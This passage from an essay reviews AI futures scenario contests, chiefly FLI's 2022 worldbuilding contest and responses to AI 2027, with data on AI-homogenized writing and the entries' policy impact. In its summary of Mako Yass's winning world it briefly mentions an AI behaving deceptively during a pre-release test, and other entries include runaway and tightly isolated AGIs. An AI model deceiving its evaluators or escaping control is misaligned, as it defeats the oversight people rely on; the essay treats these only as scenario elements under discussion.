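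The timing of AI help seems to matter. In March 2026, Dong and Yakura recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, and asked each for four metaphors about experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked without AI. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. A third wrote its own metaphors and then received five AI suggestions for explaining each one.

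The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to the average of the others, so a higher score means a less varied collection. Without AI, native speakers scored 0.421 and non-native speakers 0.398. When people used AI ideas, the scores rose to 0.457 and 0.451, and non-native speakers' metaphors were no longer detectably more varied. When people came up with the metaphors themselves and used AI only for the explanations, the scores were close to those without AI, at 0.426 and 0.409.

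The differences are small, and short metaphors are very unlike a history of the next twenty years. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) also warns that the measure may detect the length of texts before it detects their similarity. This is probably less of a problem for the metaphors than for another of Dong and Yakura's results, that the texts became more alike when they included the AI-polished explanations.

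Independent raters gave higher scores to metaphors written with AI ideas, but the weaker ones gained most. This is bad for a contest, which depends on its best entries and on the differences between them, but each entrant still has a reason to use AI. Foresight allows AI tools, and everyone who enters takes the same course first, so its recent entries may be less independent than FLI's were. It might help to ask entrants to settle on their main ideas before they open a chatbot, or to let them think in their first language. Among non-native speakers who used AI, those who used it in their first language produced slightly more varied metaphors, although the evidence for this was weaker.

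Dong and Yakura asked three AI models to play 644 different writers, using each real writer's age, education, first language and other details. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced about 75% as much variety as the people who had worked without AI. Newer models may do better, but an organiser who replaces people with many invented authors can't count on a wide range of ideas.

### Reading several stories together

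A response to *AI 2027* shows the benefit of a collection most clearly. The writer Yitzi published an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the rapid acceleration of AI until the next decade. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* agrees that this could happen, and uses shocks with a 30% chance each as an illustration. A story of the most likely path leaves out such shocks, as it does Lifland's wild events.

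If there are three independent shocks, the chance that none happens is 34%, which is higher than for any other combination. Yitzi's story includes all three, a combination with a chance of only 2.7%. Four stories, one without shocks and one for each shock on its own, would have a combined probability of 78%. A small team could write all four without 144 authors, provided it had thought of the three shocks.

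Experts can therefore deliberately design a collection of scenarios to cover a wide range of futures. CFG charted its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, which makes missing combinations easy to spot. Such a chart doesn't show possibilities its designers never considered, and outsiders with unusual ideas are most useful for finding those.

Reading many stories can, however, lead people to overestimate how likely each one is. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who worked through detailed scenarios tended to raise their estimates for too many of them, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts were the most susceptible. Someone who reads about 20 vivid but incompatible worlds and gives each a 10% chance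 has made the same mistake, since the total is 200%. A collection is a good way to find possibilities, but readers need another source for the probabilities.

The AI Futures Project also tried to pay for alternative scenarios. *AI 2027* promised thousands of dollars for the best ones, and the project offered $2,500 for any high-quality one, more than FLI's basic third prize. It named three earlier stories that would have qualified, including "AI and Leviathan" and "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years". It also offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind enough to alter *AI 2027* substantially.

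FLI asked outsiders for worlds they would like to live in, while the AI Futures Project asked them where its own story might be wrong. The second approach directs effort to the gaps in one scenario, but the project also decided which alternatives to its own scenario were good enough. Shared fashions also limited the range of bets it received. Many sceptics responded to its call for bets, but the project found that most of their proposals came down to whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028.

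## How good the entries were and what came of them

A hopeful world can be original and consistent and still make a bad plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom another commenter identified by his username, raised this objection in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's launch post in early 2022, three years before *AI 2027*. He was happy for FLI to ask for a good future but worried about how entrants would get there. Much of what decides whether AGI goes well is outside anyone's control, including the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, and whether people get a warning from a small accident before a large one. Entrants who need a happy ending will tend to assume conditions that make one easy, and a plan taken from their story may fail if the real conditions are different.

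### Luck and effort

Kokotajlo compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID, in which few people die and the economy barely suffers. Writers would have imagined a less infectious and less deadly virus, better masks and vaccines, and a public that obeyed every lockdown. A government that took its policies from these stories might have chosen lockdowns harsh enough to do a lot of damage but too weak to stop the virus.

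Some invented numbers show how badly this can go. In the story, each infected person infects two others, but in reality they infect three. A lockdown that prevents 55% of infections lowers that number to 0.9 in the story, so 1,000 new cases shrink to about 350 after ten rounds of infection. In reality, the same lockdown lowers it only to 1.35, and 1,000 new cases grow to about 20,000. Preventing 70% of infections would have worked in both worlds, but nobody in the story has any reason to suggest a stricter lockdown because the 55% one is already working.

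Kokotajlo wanted FLI to explain the problem to entrants and to mark down worlds that played "on easy mode". Entrants would start from the most realistic background they could and describe actions, even extremely difficult ones, that lead from there to a good future. People can work towards a treaty that no government supports yet, but hoping won't make alignment easier. He thought it was even more important to warn anyone who planned to act on the winning worlds about the problem.

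An FLI organiser agreed that the interesting worlds are those where people's choices make things go well, although any good outcome will probably involve some luck too. The organiser promised to think about adjusting the rules, but FLI's published ground rules let entrants make alignment as easy as they liked.

### Fiction as a goal

Another commenter, Czynski, thought the whole contest was dishonest. Czynski argued that even a good world with AGI would be strange and frightening, so a familiar-looking one must be false. FLI would therefore be lying if it used such worlds to reassure the public. Worse, Czynski warned, FLI might come to believe its own fiction and choose projects based on it. Czynski urged entrants to break the ground rules and write something plausible.

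Jackson Wagner defended the contest in the same thread, before deciding to enter it. He argued that someone who thinks AGI has a 70% chance of ending in disaster can reasonably write about the other 30%. A story with a 0.001% chance of coming true might mislead people about the odds, he said, but even a very unlikely story can describe a goal. His example was a rocket company, whose founders have to imagine the private rocket, the satellite business and the Mars colony long before any of them is likely. He conceded that the contest would tempt people to say that alignment had turned out to be surprisingly easy.

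This is a good defence of unlikely goals, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's objection to the plans. A rocket company can also learn from a failed launch and try again. But several people in this debate doubted that humanity would get a second attempt at AGI.

### What the winners took for granted

The entries give some idea of who was right. The judges' choices were not arbitrary. On 6 June 2022, before FLI announced the results, Wagner posted a recommendation of three finalists besides his own, and they went on to win a first, a second and a third prize. There were eight prizes of those ranks for the 20 finalists, so three picks made at random from the other 19 would have had at most a 6% chance of doing as well. However, the judges took public feedback into account and may have read his post.

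The winner was Mako Yass, who lives in Auckland and has a background in programming and analytic philosophy. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he entered mainly because he had seen people call the requirements impossible and thought their argument had gaps. In his world, which the podcast calls "To Light", a medicine called Brightmoss prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. Yass later explained that the flesh-eating fungus was a rumour spread by characters who refuse to take the medicine. Persuading those people not to die is the largest remaining problem in this world.

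Wagner had complained that most entrants barely worried about alignment, but Yass worried about it a great deal. He assumed that AI systems will at some point suddenly start pursuing goals of their own, and that people usually get things wrong the first time. In his world, researchers develop tests that reveal what an AI expects to happen after its release, such as human extinction within 50 years. The shock leads governments to form a global alliance, which builds a safe AGI.

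So Yass made alignment hard, but he made it fairly easy to discover the danger and persuade governments to act. In an appendix that he published before the results, he admitted that an AI might behave deceptively during the test, but argued that the test only had to work some of the time to frighten leaders into acting. He also admitted he was joking when he had a world convention agree on how to combine everyone's preferences after only a week of relaxed discussion. He didn't expect this to happen, but preferred a prophecy of quick compromise to one of endless conflict, hoping it might fulfil itself. Czynski would presumably call that propaganda, though FLI might consider it the purpose of the contest.

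Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, relies on a different scare. In 2038, military AIs on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments, and each country's response alarms the other's AI. For about a day, the US and China each believe the other is invading. Diplomats defuse the crisis, and two years later the major powers sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the top AI laboratories into one international alignment project and put chip factories and supercomputers under state control.

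"Core Central" also has a series of runaway AIs, after which alignment research finally gets proper funding. In all three worlds, which were among the more careful entries, a warning comes in time, does little lasting harm and makes people behave sensibly. This closely resembles one of the background variables on Kokotajlo's list.

Wagner at least tries to explain why governments respond sensibly. By 2038, his governments have spent more than a decade improving how they make decisions, partly through prediction markets, so they handle the scare much better than real governments handled COVID. His explanation still depends on luck at the start, because the improvements all grow out of a Chinese campaign to automate local government. Futarchy, the system of government by prediction market that Wagner's US adopts, is also controversial. One reader replied by quoting a 2021 essay by Vaintrob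 that advised effective altruists against spending money to promote it.

Wagner acknowledged these weaknesses. He wrote that real reformers would have to work hard for what his characters get by accident, and that even the people in his cooperative world might fail to align a superintelligence. He warned readers not to treat his story, or any other entry, as evidence that the alignment problem will resolve on its own.

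Michael Vassar was blunter about his own world, "Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize. Vassar is a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. In his version of 2045, DeepMind has the only AGI, Siren, and isolates it so strictly that the company monitors even people who have only heard Siren's music. Less capable AIs do most of the world's work and keep people in separate media bubbles, where many are quite content.

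On the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast, Vassar called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to have a real chance of survival. He expected humanity to survive because AGI would take much longer, but FLI's rules excluded that future by requiring AGI to arrive by 2040. He also thought the society he described was more than 70%, and maybe more than 80%, likely to fall apart well before it reached that point.

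Vassar said he had tried to avoid assumptions with less than about a 10% chance of being true. That is a reasonable limit for a single assumption, but two independent ones at 10% have only a 1% chance of both being true, and he acknowledged making several lucky assumptions. Another has already proved wrong. In his scenario, Siren is the only AI capable of important original mathematics in 2045, but general-purpose models were doing this by 2026.

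### One timeline, four years later

Although FLI did not ask for predictions, the yearly timelines make it possible to see which kinds of assumption were too hopeful. The one that dw2 submitted on 11 April 2022 has a disaster in each of its first four years, and each disaster leads to some improvement:

| Year | Disaster in the timeline | What people do about it in the timeline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
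| 2022 | A major stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady price) collapses | They come to appreciate the dangers of flawed financial systems | The stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022 |
| 2023 | AI-driven fake news provokes riots that kill more than 10,000 | They take an interest in principles for controlling AI | There were no such riots |
| 2024 | Terrorists release an engineered virus, and Iran and Israel fight a cyber war | Countries make commitments to prevent a repeat | There was no such virus, but Iran and Israel attacked each other with missiles |
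| 2025 | Floods and storms kill tens of thousands in both North America and Europe | After a rushed geoengineering trial, countries act together on the climate | There was neither a disaster on this scale nor a major trial |

The stablecoin prediction came true about a month after dw2 submitted it, and the predicted conflict between Iran and Israel was at least half right. The predicted improvements did much worse. South Korea did not begin a nationwide trial of a universal basic income in 2024, no group of 16 democracies replaced the G7, and the US president did not appoint a Secretary for the Future. The timeline also has more US states adopting ranked-choice voting in 2025, when in fact several states had banned it.

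Later in the timeline, too, people nearly always learn the right lesson from a disaster. North and South Korea fire missiles at each other in 2027 and then reconcile, and a cyber battle over Taiwan in 2028 makes every country more serious about avoiding another. One timeline is a tiny sample, but it rests on the same hopeful assumption that Yass, Wagner and the Cambridge team made.

The timeline was more cautious about AI. In it, a song made entirely by AI tops the charts in 2026. One reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025, though that is a small chart of paid downloads. In 2033 of the timeline, an AI convincingly passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but that test is easier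 than the timeline's, where the AI impresses even its harshest critics.

Wagner's story also has an event that readers can check, the Chinese campaign of 2024. Something like it happened about a year late, when many Chinese local governments began using DeepSeek's models for administrative work in early 2025. The campaign's effect in the story is harder to believe. It makes provinces so much better governed that rival countries copy them, and there is little sign of that happening.

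### What FLI did next

FLI followed the contest with several other projects, including *Imagine A World*, a podcast about eight of the worlds. It also worked on the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest with the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health & Society, a group that advises screenwriters. Entrants wrote the first episode of a television series set in a plausible, positive future, and the script had to explain how the world got there. Jones called it "very much a follow-up initiative" to the worldbuilding contest.

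The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* also includes several Foresight projects, among them the worldbuilding course, *AI Pathways*, and a February 2024 hackathon on institutions that could help people develop powerful AI safely. FLI's support therefore helped the format continue after its own contest ended.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later paid more attention to bad futures. *Tomorrow's AI*, from August 2025, shows how AI could change the world for better or worse, and FLI offered five $10,000 prizes in *Superintelligence Imagined*, its contest about the risks of superintelligence. These projects show little sign that the hopeful worlds changed how FLI talked about AI.

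The contest led to more media, courses and contests, but people who did something differently because of an entry are much harder to find. FLI had hoped to find policies worth investigating, but there appears to be no documented case of a law, research programme or FLI policy that originated in one of the 144 worlds. Jones wrote of an abundance of good ideas in the shortlisted entries but did not single any out, and each podcast episode includes a disclaimer that the ideas should not be taken as positions FLI endorses.

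Even if a policy resembled an entry, the contest might not have influenced it. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) answers the question about AGI safety with a set of "Singularity Principles" that had already appeared in a 2021 book, *Vital Foresight*. If a government adopted them, there would be at least as much reason to credit the book as the contest.

FLI's worldbuilding had led to policy work before, through its 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit. Its ideas included fiduciary AI, which would have a duty to act in its user's interests, as a lawyer does for a client. But the summit took place three years before the contest, so it shows only that worldbuilding can lead to policy work, possibly more easily when the people who might use an idea help to invent it.

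### People and money

FLI also wanted to meet collaborators from outside its usual network, and the results were mixed. Yass seems to be the sort of person it had in mind. But the Cambridge team came partly from CSER, which, like FLI, was co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, and Vassar had led an AI safety organisation. The contest did bring some entrants together. Through a call for collaborators, Vassar found one of his two teammates, Matija Franklin, a doctoral student working on AI ethics and alignment.

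The most promising lead on what came of the entries is the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. It reported that its team had won a fourth prize (The Millennium Project, 2022). FLI and the Dubai Future Foundation then paid for the first phase of its study of how to govern the transition to AGI. The study collected the views of 55 AGI leaders from the US, China, Russia and elsewhere, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026).

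According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, that study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Jerome Glenn, the think tank's chief executive, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The members included Tallinn and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Nothing shows that the contest entry, which won $1,000, led to the funding. Glenn (2021), in *SFF Org funding long form*, had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, for more than $1 million in April 2021, nine months before the contest opened. So the Millennium Project was already looking for research money, and FLI might have heard of its work without the contest. Even if the contest introduced them, FLI paid for a survey of experts and not for anything in the think tank's imagined world.

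### The audience for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* attracted far more attention from people in power than the FLI worlds did. The *New York Times* covered it on the day it came out, and Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's popular technology podcast. In May 2025 the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo and, separately, Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. No one of similar rank seems to have read any of the FLI worlds.

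Policymakers can read a scenario without changing policy. When Douthat asked whether the US might need to pause AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too. A race with China leads to the scenario's worse ending, so he either had not accepted its warning or saw no way to act on it.

The difference in attention also had a lot to do with publicity and timing. *AI 2027* had one story to promote, a co-author with a large blog audience, and a lead author whose split with OpenAI had already made the news. It came out more than two years after ChatGPT, when many people wanted to know where AI was going. FLI announced its winners five months before ChatGPT and had 20 different worlds to promote.

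The early attention also did not depend on whether the forecast was any good. The story begins in mid-2025, so hardly anyone could have checked its predictions by the time Vance said he had read it.
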